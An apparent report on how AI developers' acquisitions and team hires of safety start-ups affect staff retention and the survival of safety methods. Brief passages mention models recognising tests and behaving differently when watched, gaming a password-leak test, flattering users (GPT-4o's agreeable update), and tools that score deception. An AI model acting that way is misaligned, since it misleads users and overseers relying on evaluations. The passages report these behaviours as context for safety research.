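In a team hire, each recruit signs a new employment contract, so by Kim's mechanism, fewer should resign than after an acquisition. How many fewer depends on how freely they chose to move. The founders negotiate the move and can walk away, but a junior engineer may learn about it a week beforehand and know that the start-up will probably collapse even if she stays. She has more choice than an acquired employee, but perhaps not much more.

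Even founders who chose freely may not stay long. In August 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer, a former employee, along with some of his colleagues from the chatbot company Character.AI, and licensed the company's technology. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way*, a list of publicly reported moves, lists Shazeer as leaving Google DeepMind in June 2026, less than two years after his return.

Kim's theory is about employees who choose to leave, so Meta's decision to let the Virtue AI team go after about a hundred days is not evidence against it. A developer has much more control over dismissals than over resignations, so before hiring a team it should decide what the team will do and who will manage it. *Acqui-hires*, a study of how buyers redeploy acquired teams, supports this advice. It found that founders tended to leave early when the way the buyer integrated the team didn't suit the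 team's know-how. A team with disruptive know-how, for instance, usually moved intact into one of the buyer's existing units, and its founder got a senior position.

The motive for a deal may also affect how secure the jobs are. *Startup Acquisitions, Acquihires, and Talent Hoarding*, by Benkert, Letina and Liu, models two rivals that can each buy the same start-up. In the model, a firm may buy the start-up mainly to keep its staff from the competitor, even if the purchase would otherwise lose money, and this can make the acquired employees' jobs less stable. This is plausible because a buyer with little work for the team has little reason to keep paying it once the rival has hired someone else. The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

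### What departures cost, in an invented example

Suppose a developer pays $100 million for a start-up with 20 safety researchers, or $5 million each. If 33 per cent of them leave in the first year, an average of 13.4 remain, at about $7.5 million each. If 12 per cent leave, the rate at which firms lose ordinary recruits, an average of 17.6 remain, at about $5.7 million each.

The difference matters less after three years. With Kim's matched figures, 7.9 of the 20 people would remain, at about $12.7 million each, compared with 9.7 at about $10.4 million each under ordinary turnover. Most of the increase in cost per person therefore comes from departures the developer would have had to expect however it recruited them.

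These numbers are fairly close to those of a real deal. Promptfoo's last reported valuation was $86 million, or about $3.7 million per employee, though the deal's price is unknown.

The calculation treats the whole price as payment for the people. If the code and customers were worth $40 million, the developer would have paid $3 million per researcher, or about $4.5 million for each one who stayed if 33 per cent left. The calculation also leaves out the work people did before they left and the cost of replacing them.

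More importantly, it gives all 20 people equal weight. Perhaps two of them invented the method the developer wanted, and the other 18 are good engineers it could replace within months. The purchase may still succeed if six engineers leave, but if only the two inventors leave, the developer may have lost most of what it paid for, even though retention is 90 per cent. Ng and Stuart's finding about senior staff suggests that the second outcome is more likely than it would be if departures were random.

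### How vesting and retention pay delay departures

Acquired staff usually lose their unvested shares if they resign, and a buyer may also offer a retention bonus, a fixed sum paid to anyone still employed on a certain date.

In another invented case, the buyer converts an engineer's unearned start-up shares into $800,000, payable in eight quarterly instalments. Resigning would cost her all of it on the first day, $400,000 after a year and nothing after two years. If the buyer owes her shares instead of cash and their price doubles, so does the cost of leaving. With a single bonus of $800,000 after two years, she would have as much to lose in the last week as in the first. Once it was paid, several colleagues with the same bonus might resign in the same month.

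A rival can weaken these incentives by paying the engineer what she would give up by leaving. After a year, that would be $400,000, which is not much to a company that advertises annual salaries above $500,000 for experienced researchers. Vesting therefore makes an engineer more expensive to poach, but it won't stop a competitor that is willing to pay.

Kim found that in the first year, the gap in departure rates between acquired staff and regular hires was about the same for high earners as for everyone else. By the second year, it was 2.6 percentage points wider for high earners. He suggests that they stay until their first large block of shares vests, typically after a year, but he couldn't see their contracts.

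He also writes that high earners among the acquired staff are more likely to leave, but his own results do not support this. High earners normally leave less often than their colleagues. Being acquired narrowed that gap, but acquired high earners still left at a rate about two percentage points lower than other acquired staff.

Money paid to keep someone after an acquisition can later make it easier for them to leave. Stuart thinks acquisition payouts encourage departures, since someone with a few million dollars can afford to take a year off or start a company. Kim doubts this explains much of his result, because most of the gains go to founders, whom he excluded. The effect could be stronger at AI start-ups that sell for very high prices, where ordinary engineers may also become rich.

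Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that executives often assume generous stock options are enough to keep acquired staff, and that his results contradict this. His favourite case is Dialpad, an internet-calling company with about 40 employees that Yahoo bought in 2005. More than 70 per cent of them left within three years despite financial incentives to stay, mostly because they disliked Yahoo's bureaucracy. Cases like this show that vesting isn't enough, but it may still help, since more people might have left, or left sooner, without it.

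Vesting gives much less protection against dismissal. Unless the contract provides otherwise, an employee who is dismissed loses her unvested shares, just as if she had resigned. Some start-up staff negotiate double-trigger acceleration, under which their shares vest early if the company is sold and the buyer then dismisses them. This makes a quick dismissal more expensive for the buyer. Recruits in a team hire would need a similar clause in their new contracts, because their start-up has not been sold.

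If Promptfoo's staff have ordinary stock terms, their first large block of shares will vest around spring 2027, so the first good time to count who has stayed will be that summer.

### Retention at the four developers

Two sets of figures compare the four largest Western developers. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used a platform that tracks more than 650 million professionals to estimate how many employees stay for two years. Zeki, a company that analyses technical talent, counted arrivals and departures in research and advanced engineering jobs, as Fortune (2026) reported in August.

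| Developer | Staff who stayed two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire's rates cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and was still small then, so its 80 per cent rate is based on relatively few people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) makes the same point about Anthropic and OpenAI. Also, anyone on a four-year vesting schedule would have been only halfway through it after two years. People hired in early 2022 could have finished vesting by early 2026, after SignalFire published its report.

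Of Kim's regular hires, 65 per cent were still there after two years, so OpenAI and Meta were about average for a firm that buys start-ups, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind were above average. If Kim's two-year gap of 13.6 points applied at OpenAI, OpenAI would keep a little over half its acquired staff for two years, but this estimate is extrapolated from very different companies.

Zeki's numbers are newer, but they compare hires with departures and do not measure retention. Two developers with 1,000 researchers each could both lose 100 in a year. If one hired 2,200 people and the other hired 200, their ratios would be 22 to 1 and 2 to 1, although they lost the same share of their staff. Part of Anthropic's lead reflects how fast it has grown. In May 2025, SignalFire reported that Meta had the lowest two-year retention of the four, but three months later it called Meta the best of the big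 technology companies, partly because two engineers had joined for each one who left.

The change at Google DeepMind over time is more informative. Its ratio has fallen by more than four-fifths from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. Slower hiring could account for some of the fall, but DeepMind is clearly losing people to competitors. Of those who left in the past year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that in SignalFire's earlier data, engineers were already almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way.

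Neither SignalFire nor Zeki reports safety staff separately, and a company-wide rate could be misleading for them. Safety researchers are a small part of each workforce, so half of them could leave without changing that rate much. They may also leave for different reasons than other employees. The Superalignment researchers who resigned from OpenAI had been short of computing power, a problem that would not have affected sales staff.

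Employment data also count employees as retained when they move to other work at the same company, so reassigning the remaining Superalignment staff would not have lowered OpenAI's retention rate.

An outsider could build a better data series by listing everyone credited on a developer's safety papers in one year and checking where they work a year or two later. This list would leave out people who don't publish, including many red teamers and security engineers. In a team of 25, each departure would change the retention rate by four percentage points, so small differences between developers would mean little. A developer could use its own payroll records to produce a much more accurate count, and could separate acquired staff from other hires and resignations from dismissals.

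## Whether the methods survive

A buyer that counts only departures can misjudge which safety methods it has kept. A method can stay in use long after its inventors leave, or fall out of use while all of them still work for the developer.

### What keeps a method in use

Five red teamers might discover a way to test whether an AI agent will give away passwords. If they publish a paper, other researchers can rebuild the test with some effort. If they also release the code, a stranger can run it within hours. If they have trained a few colleagues, those colleagues can adapt the test to new agents after the five leave.

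Routine use probably protects a method best. If a developer requires every new model to pass the password test before release, somebody has to keep the test working, and a manager who wants to drop it has to give a reason. But routine can also keep a bad test in use. Newer models may have learned to recognise the password test, and staff might go on reporting perfect scores for years.

The researchers who invented a method may stay at the company but have to stop working on it. Their manager can give them other work, as OpenAI did with the remaining Superalignment researchers. Or, if a test occupies 1,000 chips for a week, executives may cancel it when a product launch needs the same chips. Secrecy also makes a method less likely to survive, though its effect is slower. If only five people are allowed to read the details, nobody else in the company can learn the method, and outsiders can't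 continue it if the company abandons it.

### Inventors after an acquisition

Patents list their inventors and usually the company that owns the rights, so economists can follow an inventor's work before and after their employer is acquired. Most of the detailed evidence on acquired researchers therefore comes from industries that patent heavily, such as semiconductors and drugs.

Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, compared acquired inventors with inventors at similar independent firms and with the buyers' own inventors. The study covered 54 deals between American firms from 1991 to 1998, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Buying companies for new competencies*. For five years after the deal, the acquired inventors were less productive than those at independent firms. They were also less productive than the buyers'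 own inventors for the first two years, but the two groups converged from the third year.

The comparisons suggest that the acquired inventors settled in, but that their output fell to the buyer's lower level. Kapoor attributes the fall partly to temporary disruption and partly to weaker incentives, since people in a large firm have less control over their work and a smaller share of the profits. At OpenAI or Anthropic, very valuable equity might make up for the lost profits, but it would not restore a researcher's control over what she studies.

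*The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger sample of 15,318 inventors and 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010. The acquired companies had about 11 inventors on average, close to the size of a small safety start-up's research staff.

Companies that get acquired may differ from other companies, for instance because they are already in financial trouble. To allow for this, Verginer and colleagues compared inventors at companies that had been acquired with inventors at companies that would be acquired later. For example, if the first group's output fell from 10 patents a year to 6 while the second group's fell from 10 to 9 over the same years, one of the four lost patents would probably have been lost anyway, and the acquisition would account for the other three. Economists call this a difference-in-differences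 estimate.

By this method, acquisitions reduced inventor retention by 13.5 per cent over five years and inventors' patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, by 35 per cent. Output fell more among inventors who stayed with the buyer than among those who left. Even a developer that works hard to keep its acquired researchers may therefore get much less from them than the start-up did.

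The decline was worse for inventors whose expertise was closely tied to the company they came from. Productivity fell less for older inventors and for those whose field the buyer already worked in. This agrees with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm makes better use of outside knowledge if it already has some of its own. On this evidence, an interpretability start-up would do better at a developer that already has an interpretability team.

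Ornaghi and Cassi found that acquisitions of drug companies were associated with a higher rate of inventors ceasing to patent. *Monopolizing Minds* (He and Xue, 2025) used US Census data and found that patents and earnings fell among inventors at both the buyer and the acquired company. The paper attributes this to reduced competition between employers, because the effect was larger where a merger left fewer firms to work for in an inventor's own field. Developers now compete so hard for AI researchers that this is probably a minor problem for most researchers. It could matter more in interpretability, where there are few employers and OpenAI considered buying one of them.

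Fewer patents don't always mean less useful work. An acquired inventor may spend two years making an old invention reliable enough to sell, and safety researchers mostly write papers and code they never try to patent. The 35 per cent figure therefore can't serve as a forecast for an AI company, but the reasons behind it, such as broken-up teams and unfamiliar managers, would apply there too.

### The trade-off in integrating a team

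After a purchase, the buyer has to decide how far to integrate the new staff into its own teams, management and systems. In *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core*, Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006) examined patent applications by 3,933 inventors whose drug companies had been bought. Integration generally reduced the inventors' productivity, most of all for those who lost the most status and became less central in the combined firm.

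These are often the people a buyer wanted most. In a start-up of 20, the inventor of the main method takes part in nearly every decision, and colleagues bring her their problems. After joining a developer with thousands of employees, she may be one senior researcher among hundreds and have to wait for someone she has never met to approve her request for chips.

Integration also has a clear benefit. *What they know vs. what they do* (Puranam and Srikanth, 2007) studied purchases of small technology firms by large established ones. It found that integration helped the buyer apply what the small firm already knew to its own inventions, but made it harder to rely on the small firm as an independent source of new ones.

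If OpenAI spread Promptfoo's engineers across its product teams, each team would quickly learn which attacks work on AI agents, but there might be nobody left whose job was to find new ones. If OpenAI kept the engineers together, they could continue that work, though the product teams would learn less from them.

Whether it is better to integrate an acquired team or leave it alone depends on how finished its method is. A working test is most useful to the buyer if many teams run it, which is a good reason to integrate the people who built it. Alignment research is mostly unfinished, and its main value lies in what the team has yet to discover, which favours leaving the team alone. AI security falls in between, because its tools work today but attackers soon find ways round them.

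Puranam and Srikanth found that experienced buyers were better at limiting the disruption, but found no evidence that they benefited more from coordination. Kapoor and Lim found that acquired inventors did better when the two firms had similar routines and a moderate overlap in skills, and when the acquired firm was large relative to the buyer. Some overlap gives the two groups a common language, but too much makes some of them redundant. A safety start-up may well share routines and skills with a frontier developer, but it will always be much smaller.

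### Purchases that end a project

Sometimes a buyer doesn't want the new work to continue. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) describes purchases that firms make to shut down possible competitors. Its leading example is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug for infantile spasms. In 2013, Questcor bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor still in development, but did not develop it.

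Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies to find out how common this is. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer had or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of condition through the same biological mechanism. After a purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue in development than those that didn't overlap. Before the purchase, the two groups had progressed similarly.

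The drop was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and where the patent on its own drug had a long time left, since the buyer had the most to lose in both cases. Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the price at which a buyer must notify the American competition authorities.

Cunningham and colleagues had to infer the motive from what happened to the drugs, so they also tested more innocent explanations. The effect appeared even when the acquired company had only one new project, which suggests that buyers were not just keeping the best of several. The researchers found no decline in the acquired companies before the sale, which suggests that the companies were not already failing. Nor do buyers seem to have wanted the scientists, since only 22 per cent of the inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive afterwards.

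"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in its sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions. The overall effect on society is less certain, because the hope of selling to a large firm also encourages people to start new projects.

The same test would be possible for safety tools, but much harder. An observer would need to show that the tool competed with something the buyer had, that work on it stopped soon after the sale, that it was not already failing, and that work on similar tools continued under buyers with no competing product. At the drug industry's rate, an observer would expect only one case in every 14 to 19 deals. Safety tools also seldom threaten a developer's main source of profit. A developer would more plausibly want to suppress a tool that makes its models look bad or helps its rivals, and comparing products would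 not reveal either motive.

Neither of the two clear safety purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic fits the pattern. Promptfoo overlapped with OpenAI's Evals product, but OpenAI closed Evals and kept Promptfoo. Opaque is closing its business, but it didn't compete with Claude, and its team is joining Anthropic, as one would expect if Anthropic wanted the engineers.

Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relayed a report in October 2026 that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a well-known security firm. Earlier that year, Trail of Bits had made plug-ins that find software vulnerabilities with Claude Code, the programming tool of OpenAI's main competitor. If OpenAI bought the firm and only those plug-ins stopped receiving updates, it would be reasonable to suspect that OpenAI had dropped them because they support a competitor's product.

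### Learning from human preferences

The best-travelled alignment method began as a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained AI systems on tasks for which it is hard to write down a goal. They showed people two short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. A separate model learned to score behaviour so that its scores predicted these choices:

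probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If both clips have the same score, the model predicts an even split. If A scores one point more, it predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose A. The system then practises whatever earns a high score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which a person made in less than an hour.

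At first, the method spread as researchers moved between OpenAI and DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 and later helped build Sparrow, a chatbot trained partly on human preferences. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021. By January 2022, OpenAI had used the method to train language models to follow instructions. Its testers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, that November.

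The method also reached Anthropic through two of its co-founders, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had co-written the 2017 paper while working at OpenAI. In April 2022, Anthropic published its own version of the method, along with a large dataset of the human choices it had collected.

Meta did not need any of the method's inventors to build Llama 2, released in July 2023. It collected more than a million choices of its own and added public datasets, including Anthropic's. By then, papers and data were enough, at least for a company with plenty of money and machine-learning staff. That year, researchers at Stanford simplified the method by removing the separate scoring model, and Meta used their version for Llama 3. Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment with rebuilding methods from papers gives some reason to expect that a company could manage without the inventors, but Llama 2 came out about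 six years after the original paper.

OpenAI kept using the method after Christiano left in 2021 and Leike left in 2024. It remains a common way to train models in 2026, although AI systems now make many of the comparisons. Anthropic began using AI comparisons for harmful requests in December 2022, giving the AI a list of written principles to apply.

The technique has continued without its original developers, but it has been less successful at its original purpose. Christiano and his colleagues wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are too complicated to write down, but people can only compare answers they understand. They also tend to prefer answers that flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too agreeable, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Superalignment team had set out to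 answer the harder question of how to supervise a model on work that people can't judge.

### Interpretability after Circuits

Chris Olah and his colleagues brought the Circuits project from OpenAI to Anthropic mainly through their own knowledge, with published articles to build on. Anthropic's team has since made interpretability part of its pre-release testing. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 launched in September 2025, researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, again drew on interpretability, so the method has lasted through several models.

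After losing Olah, OpenAI partly relearned interpretability from other groups' papers. Its 2024 study of GPT-4 used sparse autoencoders, the small networks that carry out dictionary learning, and OpenAI released its own code for them. Anthropic and a group of independent researchers had each published work using sparse autoencoders on language models in autumn 2023. In November 2025, OpenAI's researchers returned to circuits with a different approach, training small models with most of their internal connections removed so that the remaining ones are easier to trace.

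Google DeepMind got its interpretability methods from both people and papers. It already had some interpretability researchers, including Tom McGrath, who had studied what the game-playing system AlphaZero learned about chess. Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah's group at Anthropic, later led DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In July 2024 the team released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, an open model.

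Eight months later the same team announced that it was giving the technique a lower priority because a much simpler tool had been better at detecting harmful requests in its tests. No one had left the team or lost access to chips, but outsiders who saw only the drop in papers might have mistaken a sound research decision for neglect. DeepMind did not abandon the technique, and released a new set for Gemma 3 in December 2025.

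Goodfire, founded in 2024, acquired the methods almost entirely by hiring. The company says in *Announcing our $50M Series A* that its team came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. McGrath is its chief scientist. Glein, Tu and Sirenko, writing for one of its investors, also name Nick Cammarata, who had worked on Circuits, and Lee Sharkey, one of the independent researchers who helped introduce sparse autoencoders. An investor has an incentive to praise the staff, but the three researchers' careers are easy to confirm.

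Goodfire is now trying to put some of that know-how into software. Its agent Silico takes a research goal, plans experiments, runs them on the customer's own model and returns results that a person can inspect, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. If it works well, a customer with little interpretability experience could repeat published research without hiring anyone, though someone would still need to judge whether the results mean anything.

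Under the November 2026 contract that ITPro reported, OpenAI is paying Goodfire for skills that developed partly from a project OpenAI once ran, even though the articles from that project have been free to read since 2021.

These two methods are among the field's great successes, so their histories make survival look easier than it is. A method that one team used for a year and never published would leave no record to trace.

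### Tools that developers give away

Developers can also make a method less dependent on them by giving it to others. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for finding misbehaviour in models. A user describes a situation in ordinary language, for instance that a model working as an office assistant discovers fraud by its employer. One AI model then plays the people and software the tested model interacts with, and another scores the transcript for deception and other faults. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 such situations.

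Petri runs on Inspect, an open-source testing framework that the UK's AI Security Institute built, and the institute used an early version of Petri to help test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri's developer and the institute therefore used each other's code without having to hire each other's staff.

OpenAI has done something similar with its tests of whether a person or program reading a model's written reasoning can tell what the model is doing. It released datasets and reference code, and hopes other developers will report the same measurements. The release is incomplete because some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. OpenAI also later added full results to its safety reports for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the company regularly uses the method, although results added after a model's release can't have influenced the decision to release it.

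A tool that other people run can survive after its inventor stops working on it, and those people can correct its mistakes. But model developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, until a good score no longer means much. If everyone adopts the same tool, they may all miss whatever its makers forgot to look for.

Making code open also doesn't settle who decides what goes into the next version. A developer can settle that by handing the project to an outside group. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to a fund within the Linux Foundation. Independent control of a safety test would answer the doubts about neutrality that Promptfoo faces under OpenAI, provided the new owner has the money and skill to maintain the test.

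Developers can benefit from each other's safety methods without transferring them. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published their findings. Each company learned how its models performed on unfamiliar tests, but the know-how needed to run those tests stayed with the company that ran them.

### The record of the deals so far

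Outsiders know little about what happened to the people, tools or methods in most of the main safety deals of 2024 to 2026.

| Deal | People | Code or service | Use by the new owner | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco buys Robust Intelligence | Unknown | Continues inside a Cisco product | In AI Defense from January 2025 | Moved into product work |
| Meta invests in Scale AI and hires some of its leaders | Head of the safety lab in alignment work at Meta in February 2026; others unknown | Scale still publishing new tests in November 2025 | Unknown | Partly survives at Scale |
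| Red Hat buys Chatterbox Labs | Unknown | Open-source release planned | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI buys Promptfoo | Unknown | New version in May 2026, further changes in June | Offered to customers; use on OpenAI's own models unknown | Moved into product work |
| Meta hires the Virtue AI team | Let go after about 100 days | Unknown | Unknown | Team lost; fate of the methods unknown |
| Beacon buys Haize Labs | Team to form a research group at Beacon | Unknown | Team's main task is now installing AI in small businesses | Mostly diverted to other work |
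| Anaconda buys Enkrypt AI | Unknown | Promised to continue unchanged | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic buys Opaque | Team joining Anthropic | Business closing; open-source work continues | Unknown | Too early to tell |

The evidence of survival is strongest for Robust Intelligence and Promptfoo, which both had tools that customers were already using. A company that sells a tool has to announce new versions and tell customers how to use them, so outsiders can see that the tool is still maintained. Buyers don't have to disclose whether a red team's private method still works, so the table probably understates what they have kept.

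The record also mostly concerns AI security. The main exception is Scale's lab, whose leader Meta hired while Scale kept the tests. OpenAI could fill the most important gap in the record on Promptfoo by listing it in a safety report among the tools it runs on a new model before release.
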